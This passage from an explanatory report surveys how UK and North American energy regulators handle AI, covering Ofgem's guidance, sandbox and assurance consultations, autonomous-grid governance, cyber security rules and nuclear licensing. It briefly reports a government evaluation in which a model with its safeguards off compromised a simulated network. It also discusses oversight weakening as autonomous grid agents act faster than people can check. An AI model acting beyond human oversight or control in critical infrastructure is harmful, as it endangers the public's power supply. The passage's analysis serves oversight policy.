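Ofgem took up the subject after the government's 2023 white paper left existing regulators to apply its principles in their own fields. In April 2024 Ofgem published a strategic approach to AI and asked the industry for its views. Its *Use of AI within the energy sector call for input* said that the government would assess the regulator on how it guided companies to use AI responsibly, "to enable innovation through good practice".

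In its December 2024 draft guidance, *AI in the energy sector guidance consultation*, Ofgem started from the view that the existing regulatory framework was "adequate" and aimed to avoid placing additional requirements on companies. Licence holders already had to treat consumers fairly, for example, and have the operational capability to do their job.

The strength of this reasoning is that a fairness condition applies whether a clerk, a spreadsheet or a neural network sets a customer's repayments. A supplier cannot escape it by changing its software, and nobody has to settle what counts as AI. The weakness is that a general duty sets the result a company must achieve, and lets Ofgem act when the result is bad, but gives neither of them much guidance on what the company should check before it switches the system on.

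Ofgem published guidance to fill that gap, with a first edition in May 2025 and a second a year later. Ofgem's *Ethical AI use in the energy sector (version 2)* (2026) names four outcomes (safety, security, fairness and environmental sustainability) and recommends 18 practices to achieve them. Five concern governance, nine concern risk and four concern staff skills.

The governance practices start with the board, whose members should have enough expertise to question what managers tell them about AI. Small companies can make less formal arrangements. Under the risk practices, a company should first consider whether AI is the right technology compared with the alternatives. Ofgem assumes that AI systems "cannot be fully tested, nor completely explained", partly because they depend on training data and may face an enormous range of inputs. It expects the people and equipment around an AI component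 to provide much of the overall system's reliability. A company should therefore work out how the component could fail and make sure the rest of the system can contain the damage.

One way to do this is to monitor the AI with something independent of it. Ofgem suggests a second AI component of a different design, a "digital twin" (a computer model of the real equipment) or conventional protection. In the drone example in the previous section, a simple program that counted the photographs that had no score would have revealed the 200 foggy spans, however badly the image model coped with fog.

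The second edition adds a practice on transparency, which Ofgem developed after workshops in January and February 2026. Under it, companies should keep records that explain the basis of AI decisions, give users a way to escalate decisions that seem wrong, biased or opaque, and tell people in plain terms how they use AI. Ofgem added the practice because companies were using more AI agents and AI was spreading in areas that directly affect people, such as pricing and customer service.

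Ofgem prefers this approach to detailed rules because, it argues, a rulebook would have to account for every eventuality, which would be very difficult for a technology that develops so quickly. The drawback is that companies do not know when they have done enough. Suppose the power company asks whether 300 test photographs of critical defects are sufficient. Ofgem advises testing "in a proportionate manner" and warns that the uncertainty of an AI component may be impossible to determine. Two careful companies could therefore follow all 18 practices and stop testing at very different points.

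### Can Ofgem punish a company for ignoring the guidance?

Energy companies saw early on that a regulator's advice can become an obligation. The trade association Energy UK (2025) described Ofgem's draft guidance as a toolkit that companies could use to help them comply. It concluded that "failure to follow the guidance should not itself result in compliance action", and understood that Ofgem would not act where the risk to customers was low.

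The law supports Energy UK on the narrow point. Under the Electricity Act 1989, Ofgem can order a licence holder to end a breach of a licence condition or of certain statutory requirements, and can impose a penalty of up to 10% of its turnover for such a breach. The AI guidance is neither a licence condition nor one of those requirements. The Gas Act 1986 gives Ofgem similar powers over gas companies.

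Energy UK's word "itself" matters because, although ignoring the guidance does not create a breach, it can help Ofgem to prove one. Suppose two suppliers use AI to set repayment plans, and neither gives customers a way to escalate a decision that looks wrong. The first supplier's plans are affordable and its customers have no complaints, so Ofgem has no breach to pursue, even though the supplier ignored a recommended practice. The second supplier's model sets payments that hundreds of customers cannot afford, and nobody at the company notices for months. Ofgem would base its case on the duty to treat customers fairly, but it could cite the missing escalation route as a precaution that the supplier knew about and chose not to take.

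Ofgem can also make guidance binding without a new Act of Parliament. It can change licence conditions after consulting, although companies can appeal to the Competition and Markets Authority. Network companies' licences already oblige them to use their best endeavours to follow Ofgem's guidance on good data practice. A similar condition for AI would move assurance from the second legal position towards the fourth, in which the law requires it.

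Nothing suggests that Ofgem plans such a condition, but its language has become firmer. The December 2024 draft called the existing framework "adequate", while the second edition calls it "appropriate". The passage on the guidance's legal effect also no longer mentions the aim of avoiding additional requirements. Elsewhere Ofgem writes that delivering safe and fair AI "requires" companies both to comply with their regulatory obligations and to adopt good practice. Only the regulatory obligations are enforceable, but a compliance manager might read both as mandatory.

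Energy UK also raised concerns about an uneven playing field if Ofgem can enforce only against licence holders. The guidance is also addressed to technology companies and AI developers, most of which hold no energy licence. If a developer sells a faulty model to an electricity supplier, the supplier answers to Ofgem and has to recover its losses from the developer under their contract. Licence holders therefore have a good reason to demand evidence from developers before buying. A large supplier can probably get it, but a small one that depends on a global software company may have to accept whatever evidence the company offers.

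### The AI Reg Lab and the technical sandbox

Written guidance cannot answer every question about a new use of AI, so Ofgem has set up ways for companies to try out their ideas. Ofgem's *AI technical sandbox consultation outcome* (2026) distinguishes four, including the Future Regulation Sandbox, which is still a proposal.

| Tool | Purpose | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| AI Reg Lab | To explore regulatory and ethical questions about a use of AI | Discussion and analysis |
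| AI technical sandbox | To test an AI system and gather evidence about its behaviour | A test environment separate from live systems |
| Energy Regulation Sandbox | To try a product that needs some flexibility in the rules | The live market |
| Future Regulation Sandbox | To try possible rule changes before Ofgem adopts them | Before any change to the rules |

Ofgem's AI Reg Lab is a table-top exercise in which licence holders and their partners compare a real or hypothetical use of AI with Ofgem's guidance and the wider rules. Ofgem ran a pilot in February 2025, made the lab permanent that October, and planned to run it every four months. In February 2026 the participants discussed explanations and audit trails, human accountability, and dependence on outside suppliers, according to Ofgem's *AI Reg Lab February 2026* (2026).

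The July 2026 lab covered AI in decision-making, particularly decisions about investment in critical national infrastructure, the facilities and networks whose loss would seriously harm a country. Ofgem's *AI Reg Lab High level findings for licensees and stakeholders* (2026) describes the goal as "a human-led, AI-assisted decision environment" supported by high-quality data. *Ofgem AI Reg Lab*, published by AMO, an association of meter operators, likewise advises members to use AI to support human decisions, not replace them.

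These findings are a useful record of what worries the industry, but they are weak evidence about AI systems because nobody runs a system in the lab. The February findings are the participants' views, not Ofgem's policy, and companies that take part remain responsible for their own compliance. Agreement that humans should lead also doesn't show how many of a system's errors a person catches in practice. A company can find that out only by running a trial with real staff.

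Ofgem intends the technical sandbox to supply the missing tests. It asked for early views in July 2025, consulted from January to March 2026 and received 32 responses. On 3 June 2026 it approved a 12-month pilot. Selected companies will test defined uses of AI in one or more rounds, using agreed data and success criteria. Ofgem aimed to begin in late autumn 2026 if the guidance for participants and the governance arrangements were ready, and expects to publish the lessons by the end of 2027.

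Respondents strongly supported the idea and commented mostly on its details. They wanted tests of complete workflows under realistic conditions, because they would learn little from a demonstration of a model on its own. They asked for synthetic data (artificial records that imitate real ones) so that companies could test rare events without sharing confidential information. They also wanted stricter requirements for uses that affect critical infrastructure, and a clear route from a successful test to real use. Ofgem kept its design largely unchanged and promised to address these points in its guidance for participants and its expectations on assurance.

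In such a sandbox, the power company could run the drone system's image model on synthetic photographs of cracked insulators, send missing scores to a copy of its maintenance software and check whether any spans wrongly appeared safe. It would probably find faults that a test of the image model alone would miss. It would not learn how its engineers treat alerts during a busy winter, because the sandbox has no contact with live operations. Good results on synthetic photographs would also be informative only to the extent that the photographs resembled the company's own lines.

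A successful test has no legal effect. Ofgem states that taking part is not regulatory approval and does not imply that a system complies with the rules or is suitable for use. This keeps Ofgem from endorsing a product that later fails, and keeps companies from advertising such an endorsement to consumers. It also gives companies less reason to take part, since they could spend months in the sandbox and still have to make their whole case afterwards. The government plans a different arrangement for its AI Growth Lab, an economy-wide sandbox that the 2026 King's Speech promised to put into law. Ofgem expects the lab to allow temporary changes to the rules.

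### What Ofgem asked about assurance

On 17 June 2026, two weeks after it approved the sandbox, Ofgem published the AI assurance paper cited in earlier sections. The paper was a call for input, which is a request for evidence made before a formal consultation on a proposal. Ofgem reasoned that good governance does not guarantee good performance, so it wanted to know how companies could show that their policies and controls worked in practice.

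Ofgem took its working definition of assurance from the government's 2024 guide. The criteria for assurance can range from legal duties to a company's own values, so they can cover the reliability of the energy system and fair results for consumers as well as the accuracy of a model.

Ofgem divides assurance work into the same five stages as the power network example in the previous section, from design to review. It lists seven kinds of evidence: documentation, impact assessments, technical tests, monitoring in use, red teaming, independent review or audit, and incident reporting. A company would choose among these according to the risk, so a tool that summarises meeting notes might need only a short document, while one that controls switches on the network might need all seven.

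Ofgem also put forward seven principles that could shape any later guidance:

- proportionality to risk and impact;
- accountability throughout the system's life, with appropriate human oversight;
- safety, security and resilience;
- fairness and consumer protection;
- transparency in proportion to the use;
- alignment with existing energy, cyber security, safety and consumer rules;
- a focus on outcomes in practice.

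These can conflict with one another. For example, a consumer group might want a network company to publish the conditions in which its fault-detection model performs badly, but an attacker would find the same list useful. Ofgem suggests that transparency should take account of critical infrastructure, but it does not say who should see the sensitive results. One option could be to give an independent reviewer the full results and publish a summary.

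The paper lists challenges that companies had already described to Ofgem. The most important is the lack of a shared understanding of what evidence is sufficient. The others include uneven governance, limited real-time monitoring, varying standards of data checking and the difficulty of fitting AI into existing safety arrangements.

If three network companies bought the same image model, each could check it differently. The first might use it after 300 successful trials, the second might insist on a year of shadow deployment, and the third might pay for an outside audit but run few tests of its own. All three could argue that they acted in proportion to the risk. Ofgem would struggle to compare them, and the most cautious company would pay the most without knowing whether it had gained any regulatory advantage.

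Ofgem asked nine groups of questions, including how rigorous assurance should be for safety-critical uses, what part independent audits and certificates should play, and how assurance should fit with energy firms' cyber security duties. It stressed that the exercise introduced no new legal or regulatory requirements. It also promised to make the status of any future guidance clear, which suggests it had noticed the concern Energy UK raised a year earlier.

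### Three answers, and a proposal

The Chartered IIA, which represents more than 10,000 internal auditors in the UK and Ireland and has an obvious interest in a larger role for them, told Ofgem that internal audit gives boards independent and objective assurance about whether governance, risk management and controls work. Internal auditors are employees, so their work is first-party assurance, but they normally report to the board's audit committee rather than to the managers whose work they examine. On the drone project, they would be well placed to check whether the developers had reported every failed test, or whether the incident log matched the repair crews' records. They would need specialist help to judge whether 300 photographs of 50 insulators represented the network.

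Frontier Economics, a consultancy, focused on how a company should decide what evidence and controls are enough. It proposed "deployment optimisation", in which a company compares the feasible ways of configuring and controlling an AI application and chooses the one it expects to produce the greatest overall value for consumers and the energy system.

The drone system, with invented costs, illustrates the method. Suppose the company could lower the score at which its model raises an alert. The model would then catch 99 of the 100 defects instead of 95, but would raise false alarms on 10% of sound spans instead of 2%. Each check by an engineer costs £200, and each missed defect costs an average of £50,000 in repairs, power cuts and injuries.

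| | Present threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Defects caught | 95 | 99 |
| False alarms | 198 | 990 |
| Cost of checking alerts | £58,600 | £217,800 |
| Cost of missed defects | £250,000 | £50,000 |
| Total cost | £308,600 | £267,800 |

The lower threshold is better by £40,800 a year, even though more than nine in ten of its alerts would be false. The calculation gives reviewers a specific comparison to check when they judge proportionality. The result depends on the assumed cost of a missed defect. The lower threshold adds 796 checks, costing £159,200, and prevents four missed defects, so it is worthwhile only if each missed defect costs more than £39,800. A company that estimated this cost at £30,000 would choose the higher threshold. Because the estimate includes the risk of injury to the public, the company should not set it alone.

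A second difficulty is that the option with the greatest total value may come at the expense of a few people. For example, the drone system's ranking by customer numbers could keep remote villages at the bottom of the list. Frontier Economics (2026) recognises this conflict and treats it as a difficult case for its approach. Optimisation alone will not resolve it, because adding up costs and benefits does not show who bears them. The company could first set a limit, such as a maximum wait of six months for any alert, and then look for the cheapest arrangement within it. The company cannot choose every limit itself. A supplier that has to treat its customers fairly cannot justify treating some unfairly by pointing to savings for the rest.

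Oxera, another economics consultancy, supported a framework specific to the energy market, which has its own economics, incentives to innovate and risks. There is a good case for this, because a general standard would not cover how a company should weigh a false alarm against a power cut. But if each sector has its own framework, developers who sell to several may have to produce similar evidence in different forms for energy, water and transport. Oxera also described the subject as "sector-specific AI regulation", although Ofgem had said it was proposing no new requirements. If professional advisers use "regulation" this loosely, other readers may well mistake the eventual guidance for a set of rules.

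In June 2026, Ofgem asked whether good practice guidance on AI assurance would be useful. It planned to review the responses in the autumn and, if the case for guidance was strong, to consult on the detailed design in early 2027. In November 2026 it opened a consultation, *Approach to AI assurance in the energy sector*, on a proposal to introduce such guidance. This is either the consultation planned for early 2027, held sooner, or an additional one before it.

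Ofgem has chosen to issue good practice guidance, which would leave assurance in the second legal position. Companies would not need an audit or a certificate. A company that followed the guidance would have a better argument if something went wrong, but it would not be presumed to have met its licence conditions. Ofgem could go further by accepting particular evidence as a recognised route to compliance. To do so responsibly, it would need to know what evidence is sufficient, and it found no agreement on that. The sandbox may help, but its lessons are not due until the end of 2027, so the first assurance guidance could appear before them.

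### Governing a grid that increasingly runs itself

So far Ofgem has mostly dealt with AI that advises people or performs limited tasks. The government has also asked what should happen if AI begins to run parts of the electricity system. The UK government's *Review of AI deployment in the electricity networks* (2025) set the terms of an independent review by Lucy Yu, its AI Champion for Clean Energy, and mentioned the prospect of "autonomous grids". Yu (2026) reported in *Interim AI Adoption Plan* that the review had drawn on more than 80 survey responses, four round-table meetings and over 40 expert interviews. The final report, *The Grid We Need Now*, appeared on 8 September 2026.

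Yu's *AI deployment in electricity networks* makes four groups of recommendations, one of which is to establish clear governance for increasing autonomy. The others are to move the system to AI-enabled, risk-based operation and planning, ensure that consumers benefit from using electricity flexibly, and deploy proven AI tools faster. According to *Britain looks to AI to advance clean energy transition* (2026), by the Chinese news agency Xinhua, Yu recommends risk-based operation by 2035 and risk-based planning by 2036, as well as a national centre to help test AI tools and introduce them across the network.

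Risk-based operation makes governance more important. Grid operators traditionally prepare for fixed worst cases, such as the sudden loss of a major line, whatever the weather. Under Yu's proposal, they would continually estimate how likely a disruption is and how much harm it would do. Suppose an operator can pay £1,000 an hour for spare capacity, and a fault without it would cause a power cut costing £10 million. If the chance of a fault in a storm is 1 in 1,000 per hour, the expected loss is £10,000 an hour and the spare capacity is worth buying. If the chance on a calm day is 1 in 100,000, the expected loss is £100 an hour and the operator could save the money.

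The saving depends on estimating a very small probability correctly. If the true chance on a calm day were 1 in 5,000, the expected loss would be £2,000 an hour and the operator would be taking a bad risk without knowing it. By the rule of three from the previous section, an operator would need about 300,000 hours without a fault, or 34 years of records for a single line, to support a bound of 1 in 100,000. Records from many similar lines would reduce the time needed, if the lines did not share a weakness. A fixed worst-case rule is wasteful, but it does not rely on a model to judge a rare event correctly.

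Operators have a practical reason to accept more automation. Instructions from the National Energy System Operator's control room to balance supply and demand rose tenfold between December 2023 and June 2025, to over 200,000, according to the UK government's *Vision for an AI-enabled clean energy system* (2026). As batteries, electric cars and heat pumps multiply, people will have less time for each decision.

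The *Vision* is a call for evidence, which the government published on the same day as Yu's report and closed on 6 November. It neither accepts nor rejects her recommendations. The government's main response will come in the country's first "AI for Clean Energy Strategy", which will set out any changes to funding, legislation or regulation. Until then, her proposals on autonomy have no official standing, although the government's questions show that it takes the problem seriously.

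The government's call for evidence describes a future in which AI agents represent every asset on the system and coordinate continuously without waiting for human direction. It presents this as a demanding scenario rather than a forecast. The first difficulty is oversight. A control-room operator might remain formally responsible for the network yet be unable to examine the decisions of a system that processes thousands of variables a second. Ofgem's guidance and the participants in its July lab both rely on human oversight as a safeguard, but that oversight weakens as decisions become faster. Operators may also lose the skill to step in, since they would seldom practise it.

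For this reason the UK government raises the possibility of staged deployment, shadow operation and a gradual transfer of responsibility. An agent that controls large batteries, for instance, might first make suggestions that nobody acts on. Later it could act with an engineer's approval, then alone within narrow limits, and finally alone within wider ones. The company would still be able to return to an earlier stage.

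Granting autonomy in stages is sensible, but success at one stage is incomplete evidence about the next. While engineers approve each action, they catch some of the agent's mistakes, so its record overstates how well it would perform alone. Once the agent acts alone, its decisions change prices and power flows, creating conditions that did not occur in the earlier test. Software updates add to the problem, because a system that changes every week does not fit a procedure of testing first and deploying afterwards. A regulator would need to decide in advance what evidence it requires for each step and which failures would lead it to reverse that step. The government asked respondents how to stage autonomy safely but did not offer an answer.

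The second difficulty is that AI agents that are safe individually can be unsafe together. Suppose 1,000 homes in a town have batteries, and an AI agent in each one starts charging at 5 kilowatts when the price falls. Each agent does what its owner wants and passes every test of its own behaviour, so a certificate for each would be accurate. But if the price falls for all of them at once, they will draw 5,000 kilowatts together, and the local network will overload if it has only 3,000 to spare.

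The government therefore asks what effective assurance looks like for a whole system, and who is accountable when harm results from many small decisions. In this simple example, simulating all the batteries together would reveal the overload, and a rule that staggered their charging would prevent it. Real agents from competing companies would be harder to simulate, because each company would want to keep its software secret and could change it at any time. Ofgem says it based its 2026 guidance on current AI capabilities and did not try to anticipate every future change to the energy system. The strategy, or later guidance, will have to specify who runs the simulation, who must supply the software for it, and who can order the batteries to stop.

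## Cyber security rules for power networks

Ofgem's advice on AI creates no new duties, but Ofgem also enforces the Network and Information Systems (NIS) Regulations 2018, a cyber security law that places duties on "operators of essential services". According to the UK government's *Reshaping cyber regulation in downstream gas and electricity* (2026), these include electricity networks and suppliers with more than 250,000 customers, and most non-nuclear generating companies with at least 2 gigawatts of capacity. The energy department can also designate a smaller company that is important to the system.

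Under regulation 10, an operator's main duty is to take "appropriate and proportionate" measures to manage risks to the computer systems its service relies on, and to limit the damage if something goes wrong. The measures must suit the risk and take account of the state of the art. The operator must also tell Ofgem about any incident with a significant impact on the service within 72 hours of learning of it.

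This duty is about as general as the licence condition to treat customers fairly. But the Regulations also oblige operators to "have regard to" Ofgem's cyber security guidance, which means they may depart from it but cannot lawfully ignore it. No equivalent legal duty applies to Ofgem's AI guidance.

### The Cyber Assessment Framework

Ofgem uses the Cyber Assessment Framework (CAF) to judge whether an operator's security measures are good enough. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cyber security, wrote the framework but has no regulatory powers. *Cyber Assessment Framework 4.0* has four objectives: managing risk, protecting against attack, detecting attacks and limiting their impact. The objectives contain 14 principles, which divide into 41 outcomes.

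Each outcome has a table of indicators. An assessor normally needs to find every indicator in the "achieved" column to award that grade, while one indicator in the "not achieved" column is normally enough for a fail. Some outcomes also allow "partially achieved". The indicators are meant to guide expert judgement, and the NCSC warns against using them as a checklist. The regulator sets a target, called a profile, that specifies the grade an operator needs for each outcome, and not every operator has to achieve all 41.

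The paperwork can be heavy. Government departments use the same framework, and UK Government Security's *GovAssure detailed contributing outcome summary guidance* calls for a summary of up to 1,500 words on every outcome. A full set of summaries could exceed 60,000 words, not including the evidence.

The "Assurance" outcome shows what the evidence looks like. It requires an operator to have gained confidence that its security works, and has five indicators of success. The network company from earlier sections opens and closes switches from its control room. A firewall separates the control system from the office network, and the company says an intruder in the office network could not reach the switches.

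Under the first indicator, the company must check that its protection works and keeps working, so it hires a tester to try to get through the firewall and repeats the test after every major change. The second indicator concerns the choice of method. An attempted break-in on live equipment could cut off customers' power, so the tester uses a replica, and the company records how the replica differs from the real system. The third is that an outsider could check that the company's confidence is justified, so the company keeps the tester's raw logs as well as the summary.

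Suppose the tester finds that a maintenance supplier's remote connection bypasses the firewall. The fourth indicator requires the company to deal with such faults promptly, so the company closes the connection and has the tester try again. Under the fifth, the company reviews its methods, asks why earlier tests missed the connection, and adds suppliers' access to the next test.

The company could still fail by taking a vendor's claims at face value, for example if it bought an AI tool for sorting control-room alarms and relied on the brochure's description of its security. It could also fail by assuming that security is good because nothing has gone wrong. The rule of three does not justify this assumption, because quiet months are not independent, representative trials. An attacker chooses when to strike and may spend those months preparing.

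Ofgem's *NIS Supplementary Guidance and CAF Overlay for DGE Sector* (2023) adapts the framework to gas and electricity. It is two years older than CAF 4.0, but this outcome has barely changed since. NCSC's *Cyber Assessment Framework V4.0* (2025), which records the revisions, shows mostly small changes in wording.

### Who assesses, and what Ofgem can do

Operators first assess themselves, and they report to Ofgem each year. Ofgem's *NIS Security Assurance Guidance (Concept) for Downstream Gas & Electricity* (2025) adds an Assurance Programme Plan, which lists the audits, exercises and technical tests an operator intends to carry out. Ofgem planned to apply the new reporting in full from July 2026. It recommends testers from NCSC-accredited schemes but accepts others of an equivalent standard who have no conflict of interest. Operators can submit certificates under standards such as ISO 27001,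 on information security, if they explain how the certificate's scope fits the relevant outcome.

Ofgem uses all this to judge how much confidence to have in the operator. If it has too little, it can send inspectors, appoint an outside firm or direct the operator to hire a firm Ofgem approves. Inspectors may enter premises, copy documents, take statements and order tests, and the operator may have to pay the reasonable costs.

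Once Ofgem orders an inspection, cyber security assurance is therefore required by law, which is the fourth legal position. It is less clear whether the law requires the yearly plan, because Ofgem calls the plan a requirement but also says that the guidance is not meant to add to the Regulations. An operator might not be in breach just for sending no plan, but Ofgem could demand the same information in a formal notice, which the operator would have to obey.

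When an operator falls short, Ofgem can serve an enforcement notice that specifies what to put right and by when. It can also impose a penalty, and paying it does not release the operator from the notice. Ofgem's *Network and Information Systems Enforcement Guidelines and Penalty Policy* (2022) describes three maximum amounts:

- £1 million for lesser breaches, such as failing to cooperate with an inspection;
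- £8.5 million for a "material" breach, such as inadequate security or failing to report an incident;
- £17 million for a material breach that caused, or could have caused, a significant risk to the service.

Ofgem can therefore impose the highest penalty without waiting for a power cut. A company with very poor security might obstruct inspectors because the maximum fine for obstruction is low, but Ofgem can still pursue the company for the poor security itself, and it treats concealment as a reason to increase a penalty. Operators can appeal to a tribunal, which reviews whether Ofgem acted lawfully and does not decide the case afresh.

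### Extending the rules to smaller companies

The NIS thresholds date from 2018, when large companies supplied most of Britain's power. Since then, wind farms, solar farms and batteries have spread generation among many smaller companies. In December 2025, attackers targeted about 30 energy sites in Poland. They failed to interrupt supplies but could have affected more than 500,000 customers. Basic precautions would have closed most of the security gaps they used.

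The UK government cited this attack in March 2026, when the energy department and Ofgem consulted on two changes. They proposed to review which services and companies the NIS Regulations cover, with advice from the National Energy System Operator. They also proposed a licence condition requiring all of Ofgem's licensees (just over 1,400) to meet a minimum standard.

The model for this minimum was Cyber Essentials, a government scheme covering firewalls, secure settings, user access, malware protection and software updates. Companies can earn the basic certificate through a verified self-assessment. For Cyber Essentials Plus, an independent assessor tests the controls.

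The consultation paper argues that the benefits will outweigh the costs, but its figures only partly support this. Certification costs a large organisation £31,459 on average, including the controls themselves, and a significant attack on a large utility costs an estimated £436,443. The certificate would pay for itself within a year if it cut the annual chance of such an attack by about seven percentage points, but the paper doesn't estimate that reduction. It cites a survey in which 43% of businesses reported a breach or attack within a year, but that figure includes minor incidents. Certified organisations are also 92% less likely to claim on cyber insurance, though they may have been more careful to begin with. The calculation leaves out the harm to customers when an energy company fails, which is the best argument for the rule.

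Cyber Essentials was designed for office computers, so its controls can be unsuitable for operational technology, the computers that monitor or control physical equipment. Even if a wind farm held a valid certificate, Ofgem might learn little from it about the controllers in the turbines.

The department and Ofgem decided in August 2026 to go ahead. The minimum will build on Cyber Essentials Plus, and they will consult on its exact content in 2027, according to Pinsent Masons' *Plans to bolster cyber resilience in Britain's energy sector*. If the final rules keep the independent test, even the smallest licensee will need third-party assurance of its cyber security.

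Changes to the NIS thresholds depend on the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced in November 2025. According to Kennedys' *The bill reshaping the cyber security landscape (UK)*, the Bill would also extend the NIS rules to data centres, critical suppliers, companies that manage other organisations' IT, and large load controllers. The House of Commons debated the Bill's remaining stages on 16 June 2026, and the House of Lords was due to begin examining it in detail in committee on 1 September. Compliance Hub, a website that tracks such rules, expected the Bill to become law in late 2026 but to have little practical effect until about 2028, because ministers must first write detailed regulations.

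Load controllers are companies that remotely adjust customers' equipment, such as car chargers and home batteries. The Bill would cover those controlling at least 300 megawatts, equivalent to 60,000 home batteries of 5 kilowatts each. The energy department has already consulted on a CAF profile for them (DESNZ, *Large Load Controllers*, 2026). A company controlling only the 1,000 batteries that overloaded a town's network in the previous section would fall below the threshold, because they total 5 megawatts. A company above the threshold would have to protect its software from intruders, but that would not stop the batteries from all charging at once.

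### Mandatory standards in North America

North American rules are more specific. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a non-profit body, writes reliability standards for the high-voltage grid. Once the US federal energy regulator approves them, they bind American grid companies by law, and most Canadian provinces enforce them too. NERC's critical infrastructure protection (CIP) standards cover security. For important systems, for example, they require companies to check for new security updates at least every 35 days and assess vulnerabilities at least every 15 months.

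At least once every three years, NERC's regional bodies audit the companies that run the grid in real time. The maximum penalty in the United States is more than $1.5 million per violation per day. In 2019 one utility agreed to pay $10 million to settle 127 violations.

Companies know what the American rules require of them, and an auditor can easily check whether 35 days have passed. It takes judgement to decide whether a British operator has "gained confidence" in its security. The drawback of the American approach is that a company may concentrate on the records an auditor will request, even if its greatest weakness lies elsewhere.

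The CIP standards have no separate category for AI. They cover a computer system if its loss, failure or misuse could, within 15 minutes, harm equipment that the grid needs to operate reliably. An AI controller that adjusts voltage automatically would normally be covered. The drone system that ranks repairs would not, because a bad ranking takes weeks or months to do harm.

An AI tool that advises control-room staff is harder to classify. It may suggest which switches to open after a fault but leave the decision to an operator. Its failure may change little if staff treat it as one opinion among several, but if they come to act on its suggestions within minutes, a wrong or manipulated one could have almost the same effect as an automatic command. Companies should therefore classify the tool by how staff use it, and review the classification as that use changes.

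If the rules cover a tool, the company must restrict access, authorise changes to the software, check that security controls still work afterwards and manage risks from suppliers. These checks might miss the most important effect of an update, because a retrained model could give worse advice while using the same accounts, network connections and security settings as the old one. The information rules may still apply to an advisory tool that does not meet the 15-minute test, for instance if staff paste protected details of the control system into an external chatbot.

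Fixed testing intervals are also a problem when attackers' tools improve quickly. In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had compromised a simulated company network in every completed run, which the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never done. However, the model's safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model extra starting access. A company whose last test simulated a weaker attacker may need a new test well before the next one is due.

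### Guidance on AI in control systems

The most specific advice on AI in such systems is voluntary. In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), its Australian counterpart and partner agencies, including Britain's NCSC, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The table applies its four principles to the switching tool and gives examples of the records a network company might keep.

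| Principle | Possible evidence |
|---|---|
| Understand AI | A list of the tool's known ways of failing; records of staff training, including practice without the tool |
| Consider the use of AI in operational technology | A comparison with simpler software; a map of the data leaving the control system; contract terms on updates and data use |
| Establish governance and assurance | A named person responsible for the tool; test results from a replica of the network; a record of each new version |
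| Build in safety and security | Limits on what the tool can do; logs of its advice and the operators' decisions; a tested way to switch it off |

The agencies prefer designs that send data out of the control system without giving the AI permanent access to that system. They also strongly advise against using large language models to make safety decisions in these settings. An operator could follow this advice by using a language model to summarise alarms and conventional protection equipment to determine when to disconnect a line.

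None of this binds an operator. Even in Britain, the duty to have regard to guidance covers only the regulator's guidance, and the NCSC is not the regulator. Ofgem could bring the principles under that duty by adopting them in its own NIS guidance. The principles might also matter indirectly, because an operator's security must take account of the state of the art, and advice from several national agencies is reasonable evidence of it.

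Other American frameworks are voluntary too. The Department of Homeland Security's *Roles and Responsibilities Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure* (2024) divides recommended tasks among cloud companies, AI developers, infrastructure operators and others. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a general *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), which it adapts to particular subjects in "profiles". In December 2025 it published a draft profile on cyber security and AI, and in April 2026 it issued a concept note for a profile on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure. The concept note only outlines planned guidance, so operators could not yet use it as a set of criteria.

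NIST's general framework covers accuracy, safety and harmful bias as well as security. An American utility that used it for the drone system would ask whether the model misses cracks and whether remote villages wait too long for repairs. The CIP standards cover neither issue, but unlike the framework, they are enforced through audits and fines.

### Can cyber rules carry AI assurance?

Using cyber rules for AI assurance is attractive because large energy companies already report to Ofgem on security, test their systems and admit inspectors. Much of the evidence, including change records, access logs and suppliers' contracts, would serve both cyber security and AI assurance. Ofgem asked how the two should fit together in its 2026 paper on AI assurance.

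The framework already covers some AI risks. In the NCSC's latest version, one indicator requires restrictions on automated decisions that could harm essential systems. A network company could meet it by limiting how many switches an AI agent may open in an hour. Another indicator requires operators to understand how automated decision-making works and be able to replicate its decisions. This is hard with language models, which can answer the same question differently each time. The company would have to keep the exact model version, the inputs and the settings, and an outside supplier may not make all of these available. Both indicators appear only in the "achieved" column, so an operator whose target is "partially achieved" need not meet either.

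The larger gap is in the duty itself, which concerns the security of systems and the continuity of the service. Suppose an AI model underestimates tomorrow's demand by 10%. If an intruder altered its data, the company has a cyber security failure. The grid would be just as short of power if the error came from drift or from training on too many mild winters, but there would be no breach of security and every computer would be running normally.

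Ofgem has penalised companies for failures unrelated to cyber attacks. In 2021 it required National Grid ESO, which then ran the electricity system, to pay £1.5 million for failing to provide accurate and unbiased demand forecasts, the trade news site Current± reports. In 2024 it confirmed a £1.7 million penalty on Hudson Energy for overcharging. A supplier with excellent cyber security could still have an AI model that overcharged customers, and the NIS Regulations might not cover its billing software, because they can leave out supporting and back-office systems.

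The NCSC allows regulators to add outcomes to the CAF where their sector has its own cyber security needs. An outcome on fair pricing would have no basis in Regulation 10, and an operator could reasonably challenge a NIS penalty for failing to meet it. Ofgem would have to rely on licence conditions to close the gap on accuracy and fairness.

Cyber security also requires more secrecy than is acceptable in some AI assurance. Ofgem may delay or withhold details of a NIS case to avoid helping attackers. That is sensible for a weakness in a control room, but customers who suspect that a pricing model treats them unfairly need to know what it does and how to challenge it. Ofgem could use the same inspectors to check logs and change records in both kinds of case, but it would need different experts to judge the pricing model's results and different rules on what to publish.

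## Nuclear power, where the operator must prove safety first

The operator of a British nuclear power station must show that its plant is safe before running it, whereas an electricity network company can introduce an AI system without asking Ofgem first. The nuclear operator needs a site licence under the Nuclear Installations Act 1965, and operating without one or breaking a licence condition is a crime. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), an independent public body, grants the licences and enforces their conditions. According to ONR's guidance to inspectors, Condition 14 requires operators to have adequate arrangements for producing safety cases. A safety case is the kind of structured argument that was optional for the drone company. Here it is compulsory, which puts assurance in the fourth legal position.

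The licence conditions apply to anything that could affect nuclear safety, whether it is a pump, a procedure or a neural network, and do not single out AI.

### The licence and the power to withhold permission

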